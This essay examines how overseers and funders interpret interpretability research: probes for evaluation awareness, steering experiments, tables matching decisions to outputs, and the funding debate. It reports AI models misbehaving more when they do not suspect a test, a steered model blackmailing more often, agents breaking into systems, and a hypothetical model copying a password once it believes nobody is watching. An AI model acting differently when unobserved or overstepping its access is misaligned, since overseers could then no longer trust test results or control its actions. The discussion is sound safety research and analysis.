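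Researchers can fix some choices in advance and still explore. In a draft report on evaluation awareness, Jonnalagadda (2026) combined an exploratory study of eight models with a preregistered replication, so readers can tell which result the analyst had less freedom to shape.

### How findings go wrong between desks

Uncertainty tends to disappear as people summarise each other's summaries. The fictional team might accurately write that misbehaviour rose from 2 runs to 15 under steering. A manager might shorten this to "the model misbehaves seven times as often when it doesn't suspect a test", which the evidence doesn't support.

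The steering result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed as it was retold. Hua wrote that suppressing awareness "would sometimes increase" misaligned responses, which fairly describes rates from 0% to 9% depending on the direction. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reported the result as "a more realistic 8% misalignment rate", which implies that steering had revealed how the model behaves in real use. The simplest way to prevent this misreading is to put the control in the same sentence as the result: misbehaviour rose to 15 runs with the awareness direction and to 12 with a random one.

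Another mistake is to treat the name of a probe or feature as a description of what it detects. One probe in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment had an AUROC of 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark but 0.477, about chance, on real conversations. The benchmark's prompts all began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the awareness label with an AUROC of 0.973. Noël similarly found that a direction with no information about evaluation could reproduce a substantial part of published awareness scores.

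Even an accurate label may be too broad for a decision. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that a user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A reviewer who reads only "evaluation awareness: 30%" can't tell which thought is common, or whether awareness makes the model look safer or less safe. The report should therefore describe how the team built the probe and what else activates it.

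Striking examples can mislead even when every number is correct. Suppose that in one of the 15 steered runs, the model writes that nobody is watching and then copies a password. In most of the others it overlooks a minor restriction without comment, and the 12 control runs look much the same. Many reviewers who saw a slide with only the password transcript would conclude that the model had been hiding bad intentions. The three sets contain 29 misbehaving runs, so the team can give reviewers all of them. If there were thousands, it could draw a random sample from each set.

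Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders check the interpretation too. Cotra wants evaluators to share enough evidence for readers to form their own views, which would also help them tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Confidentiality limits this. For example, METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, but not its prompts. *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that outside evaluators must justify each piece of information before they can release it. An auditor would do better to agree on access to all misbehaving runs, including the controls, before anyone knows what they contain.

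### Matching decisions to outputs

The table applies the same approach to the main decisions of the four overseers, and to one that a court makes.

| Decision | Suitable output | Required validation | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: which tests to rewrite | Probe flag rates for each scenario | False alarms on real requests in the same format; comparison with the model's own answers | Reading the overall flag rate as the share of tests the model recognised |
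| Developer: which requests to block | A probe, with a language model for uncertain cases | Error rates on real traffic, long prompts and new attacks | Training the model against the probe and still trusting its score |
| Auditor: where to look for a hidden flaw | SAE features or NLA descriptions | Success rate compared with chat alone and with a list of guesses | Reporting a lead as a confirmed flaw |
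| Auditor: what caused a behaviour | Effects of edited prompts or steering | Many random directions of equal strength; repeated runs | Taking a feature's label as the cause |
| Reviewer: how far to trust good test results | Misbehaviour rates with and without steering, for each scenario | Threshold, directions and strength fixed in advance | Quoting the highest steered rate as the model's true rate |
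| Regulator: whether evidence supports a risk claim | A list of the evidence behind each claim, with error rates | Independent reruns, including models with and without planted flaws | Treating a clean report as proof of safety |
| Court: whether a person received an adequate explanation | A counterfactual | Rerunning the decision with the changed data | Accepting a ranking without asking for its reference group |

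## Funders deciding whether to support research without an immediate use

Many interpretability researchers are working on results that no overseer currently needs for a decision. Funders, such as foundations, government agencies and AI companies assigning their own staff, must still decide whether to support this work or other safety research. Much of the public argument about whether interpretability is useful is about this choice. Critics mainly target mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, and especially the ambition to reverse-engineer a whole model.

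### The case for spending less

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability is often the wrong means to the goals people cite for it, such as decisions that are justified or free of discrimination. People can often reach those goals in other ways, so a funder who makes interpretability the goal may overlook a cheaper solution. In the loan example, the regulator learned more about discrimination from refusal rates than it would have from a circuit diagram. The argument is weaker where no other means is known, as with a backdoor whose trigger appears in no test. Krishnan's argument suggests that a funder should pay for progress on a problem and let applicants choose the method.

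Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI safety. For any task one might attempt with interpretability, Segerie wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it". The post reviews the ways interpretability might reduce risk, most prominently by detecting deception. It uses researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer a way to combat deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a model might have no plan to deceive until it had an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle, so reading the model's activations beforehand would reveal nothing.

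Another proposed approach was to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that features aren't dangerous individually. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that merely recognises guns, and a harmful ability can arise from a combination of harmless parts.

Later events support some of this. Segerie expected that if a company discovered deception in a model, it would probably do so by prompting, and Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident relied mostly on behaviour. But Segerie doubted that steering would add much to what prompts could do. Two years later, Anthropic used steering to estimate how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise a test, which is hard to do with a prompt.

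Orgad and colleagues cite Stephen Casper's criticism, also from 2023, for the claim that weak evaluation holds back practical tools. By their account, researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, on small models and simplified tasks. Many studies of language models examine the choice of a single next word, whereas users receive long answers. If these tests can't distinguish a useful method from a useless one, a funder learns little from a successful paper. That is a reason to pay for better tests, and to cut the budget only if nobody will run them.

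In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for cutting funding for mechanistic interpretability. They point out that AI models consist of huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, and that scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules. They also argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation were complete, nobody would have needed such a large model, and an incomplete one probably omits the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

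The compression argument counts against trying to explain a whole model, but overseers rarely ask for such an explanation. For example, Anthropic's auditors wanted to know why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, and "faulty translation data" is a short and sufficient answer. The argument is stronger against a developer's claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim must also hold in unusual cases.

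Some critics argue that a network could hide deception as securely as encryption hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks are possible in principle, but argues that training can find only some kinds of network, and that these are probably not so well encrypted. This removes one reason to think interpretability research must fail, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed.

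Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results. In one study, saliency maps, a type of heatmap for images, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones in another dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of effort "roughly nonexistent" and want funders to plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed.

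They would still pay for research on activations. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change a model's behaviour. Probes and steering work in much the same way. The essay is therefore partly a proposal to move money between kinds of research on model internals, and the evidence since 2025 supports it fairly well. Probes now monitor requests to Gemini, and Nanda said in a talk that the ambition to reverse-engineer models had contributed nothing to the steering of Sonnet 4.5.

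### How much influence the research has had

In 2024, Mosbach and co-authors examined the influence of interpretability research. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mainly for their concepts. In most citations, they do not credit the paper with changing how anyone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

This is better evidence than a list of failures because a critic did not pick the cases. But it measures influence only through publications. A developer who changes a training set after reading a paper may never write about it, and a concept may take several years to lead to a method. Authors may also cite a well-known paper out of politeness, so citations may overstate even the conceptual influence.

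The share of papers flagged at the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8%, is harder to use because one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a paper. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would need to object to only about 8% of papers to produce that share. The authors also chose to submit to a workshop about practical use, so the field as a whole might do worse. The reviewers judged whether a paper could lead to action, not whether anyone later acted on it.

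Incentives may partly explain why interpretability research has had little practical influence. Orgad and colleagues complain that conferences accept interpretability papers for their novelty without requiring an application, and that reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". A funder can correct this more easily than an individual researcher, for instance by paying a second team to test a published finding on a large model and compare the results with those of prompting and fine-tuning.

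### Curiosity and urgency

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the critics with the history of glassmaking. By 1600, Venetian craftsmen on the island of Murano were making spectacles, a use of glass that must have seemed hard to improve on. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey sought a patent for a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, raised the magnification from three to twenty times and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

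Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity. For the first time, researchers have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart to study what thinking, belief and meaning are. His main reason for interpretability, though, is to help people understand what AI systems have learned. For example, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, and grandmasters could then learn them.

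A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to inform the dispute over whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. For funders, the correction suggests backing people who have an important question even if they have no application.

In the story, buyers with practical needs had already paid for the glass and the lenses, so pointing the telescope upwards cost almost nothing extra, a point Bau does not discuss. The story therefore supports letting researchers use tools built for safety work to pursue their own questions, but it is weaker support for a large programme with no practical purpose from the start. Funders also cannot use it to estimate how often such curiosity leads to discoveries, since people rarely retell stories about astronomers who saw nothing new.

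The strength of Bau's argument depends on what the funder values. A science foundation may value a discovery like the moons of Jupiter for its own sake. But a funder who wants only to reduce the risks from AI has to believe that understanding will eventually help someone make a decision.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the case for that second kind of funder in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants interpretability to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He reasons that such models may arrive soon, people should not rely on them without understanding them, and the research takes years, so the spending has to start now. He also mentions wider benefits, such as making sense of AI predictions about proteins, which are often accurate but teach biologists little.

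Urgency makes success more valuable without making it more likely, and a short deadline counts against research that needs a decade. Amodei hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years of writing. A funder who expects dangerous models sooner than that should prefer methods that will be ready earlier. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the opinions of Anthropic's leaders should not determine how much attention the field gets.

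In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to a milder sceptic, who would rather keep improving models and wait to see whether analysis is worthwhile. Potts accepts that this may be reasonable, but thinks this sceptic should hope someone else is willing to do it. This is an argument for the field to exist, but it doesn't establish how large the field should be.

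### Proxy tasks as a compromise

Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a middle course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A team first names a real goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently in tests. Since those models don't exist yet, the team then picks a proxy task that tracks the goal and can be measured on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would make the team believe it had come closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would pass a poor proxy task but miss strategic deception.

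The team lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they can extend the period once. The confirmation must rest on more than interpretability concepts. Finding that a steering direction makes a model blackmail more often would count because it shows a change in behaviour, but a feature whose label mentions tests is only weak evidence.

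This rule came from the team's experience in the first half of 2024, when it measured its sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what level would make the tool useful, and Nanda recalls learning little in those months.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the two aims cannot coexist. Studying internals takes extra work, and reviewers then compare the results with those of black-box methods that don't require it. Research continues if it scores well, but it may not be the research that explained the most. This is a real danger, but a proxy task can test an explanation directly by having researchers predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, as CHIVE later did.

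In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of the greatest breakthroughs, giving Newton and Darwin as examples. Richard Ngo had made a similar argument in reply to Segerie's post. Others replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

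The DeepMind team agrees with the critic that some researchers should follow curiosity alone, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks the next researcher to be hired or funded should lean towards practical work, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want all such research to stop either, and Bau doesn't want all of it to be impractical. They disagree mostly about proportions, and none of them gives a figure.

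The best-known practical success also fits neither side neatly. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began steering Sonnet 4.5 because they wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks valuable for confirming a result at the end but not much help during the research. However, his team had early access to a new model that hardly anyone had examined, so almost any exploration might have found something. A funder should be more cautious about giving the same freedom to a group studying a small, old model.

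### From induction heads to Mamba

The claim that useless findings later become useful needs an example that someone really did consider useless, such as induction heads. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues followed in 2022. In his 2023 post, Segerie joked that researchers were on their way to reverse-engineering a text-search function.

An induction head helps a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose an article mentions "Harbour Street" and, a page later, the word "Harbour" appears again. Another attention head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Street" is marked "Harbour". The induction head finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Street" comes next. The model can do this even with names that weren't in its training data, so this is a simple form of in-context learning,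 which means learning from the prompt without changing the weights.

The use came in the design of a different kind of network. A state-space model reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In a traditional one, the summary *h* changes by the same rule at every step:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current word in numerical form, and *A* and *B* are fixed after training, so the model can't keep "Harbour Street" and discard the filler around it. According to Orgad and colleagues, induction heads supplied a mechanism that these models lacked, and this directly influenced Gu and Dao's design of Mamba. In Mamba, *A* and *B* depend on the current word, becoming *A*(*x*ₜ) and *B*(*x*ₜ), so the model can keep some words and discard others.

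A finding that a well-informed critic had mocked influenced the design of a new architecture within about three years after the finding was first described. This shows that research without an immediate use can become useful later.

The example gives much weaker support to the general claim. Orgad and colleagues chose it because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the findings from 2021 that led to nothing. Interpretability also may not have been essential. Segerie points out that researchers could measure the copying ability without looking inside a model, by giving it a random series of words to repeat. A designer with that test might have noticed what state-space models lacked without knowing how other networks copied.

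The use was also not one a safety funder would have hoped for, because Mamba gave developers another way to build language models without giving overseers a new way to check them. Segerie had warned that successful interpretability could speed up AI capabilities, and such a funder might have to count this result as a harm.

A second case is closer to an overseer's needs. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, with keys that match a pattern and values that supply what follows. They recommended no particular action. By 2022 Meng and colleagues had used the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues count this among the field's successes but say such targeted repairs are not yet fully practical.

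### What research groups now pay for

Google DeepMind announced its change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar one. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

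The reasons have more to do with changes in the models than with disappointment in the older research. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading transcripts may reveal less. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now works on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

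Basic research continues there on a smaller scale or at a different level, and the same update still includes work on the basic science of how models think and generalise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of the Jacobian Lens, which reads likely words from activations. The original averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and learns which groups to discard, and it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Auditors could use it right away, although no overseer had asked for it.

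Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is trying to automate much of this work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train one AI system on a large collection of experiments on another, so that the first can answer questions such as whether the second has a hidden objective. The training includes oversight tasks with checkable answers, so the practical test is part of the research.

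Companies are also interested in interpretability research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or partnership. The talks are weak evidence of whether the research works, but they suggest that foundations are no longer the only possible source of funds.

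These changes weaken the case for DeepMind's advice about what an additional researcher should work on. In 2025 the team could argue that practical work was neglected. Two leading companies now give it priority, so a foundation that follows the same advice may pay for something a company would have funded anyway. It might achieve more by funding work on questions that take longer than 18 months to answer, or independent tests of the companies' methods.

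### When research without a use is worth funding

A funder can treat such research as an option, in which a small payment now buys the chance to invest more later. Suppose a pilot project costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a promising idea. Developing a promising idea costs another 10 and succeeds 40% of the time, and a success is worth 100. A funder who commits the full 11 at the outset succeeds only 4% of the time and loses 7 on average. A funder who continues only after a promising pilot does better:

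average gain = −1 + 0.10 × (0.40 × 100 − 10) = 2

The figures are invented, but the difference between the two funders applies generally. Research with a small chance of success can be a good investment if the funder is able to stop paying for it.

The funder can stop after the pilot only if a test can recognise a dead end. If half of the dead ends pass the test, the funder wastes 10 on each of them, and the average gain of 2 becomes a loss of 2.5. The funder loses on average if more than about 22% of dead ends pass. Casper's complaint about evaluation therefore matters to funders, because with tests worse than this, even the pilot is not worth paying for.

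If half of the successes arrived too late to influence anybody, the average gain would fall to zero. The profit from developing a promising idea would also fall to zero if cheaper methods could by then deliver 75 of the 100, and the funder would lose the cost of the pilot. Krishnan's and Segerie's arguments are relevant to this calculation because the payoff is only what interpretability adds to the alternatives.

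That addition could grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could become less effective. Research on internals would then resemble insurance, because researchers could not build a replacement quickly. This argument applies only to methods that might do the monitoring, not to every interesting question about neural networks.

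Grants also help researchers develop skills. The DeepMind team thinks the skills and tools of mechanistic interpretability transfer well to practical safety problems. It describes steering Sonnet 4.5 as a job best done by interpretability researchers, even though the steering explained little about the model. A funder can reasonably count these skills as a benefit of research that missed its original goal. But the same people might have developed them sooner if they had trained on practical problems from the start.

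### What would count as failure

A funder needs to set a deadline for research to prove useful, because the claim that it may still turn out to be useful can never be proved wrong. The research in the two cases above took between one and about three years to be put to use. Three years is therefore a reasonable first deadline, although it is based only on successes, and some slower ones may not have happened yet.

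For a funder concerned with safety, a programme has failed if, by that date, nobody has used its findings to beat a simple baseline on a task that an overseer does. This holds even if the research is cited, because the Mosbach study found that a field's work can be cited without changing practice. An earlier warning sign is a measure that keeps improving although no one can say what value would be good enough.

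A funder who shares Bau's aims needs a different test, because an accurate theory of how models represent meaning would be a success even if no one ever used it. For this funder, the programme fails if its explanations don't predict anything new. The explanation of the BERT neuron failed in this way when the neuron's apparent meaning vanished in a second dataset. Researchers could state what they expect to find in the next generation of models, and a funder could check those predictions when the models appear.

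Individual failures are weak evidence that a funder was too hopeful. With the invented figures, only 4% of pilots ever lead to a success, so even if every assumption were right, a funder would have a 44% chance of seeing no successes in 20 pilots. That chance falls below 5% after about 75 pilots. Promising ideas should be more common than successes, so about 30 pilots without one would be equally strong evidence.
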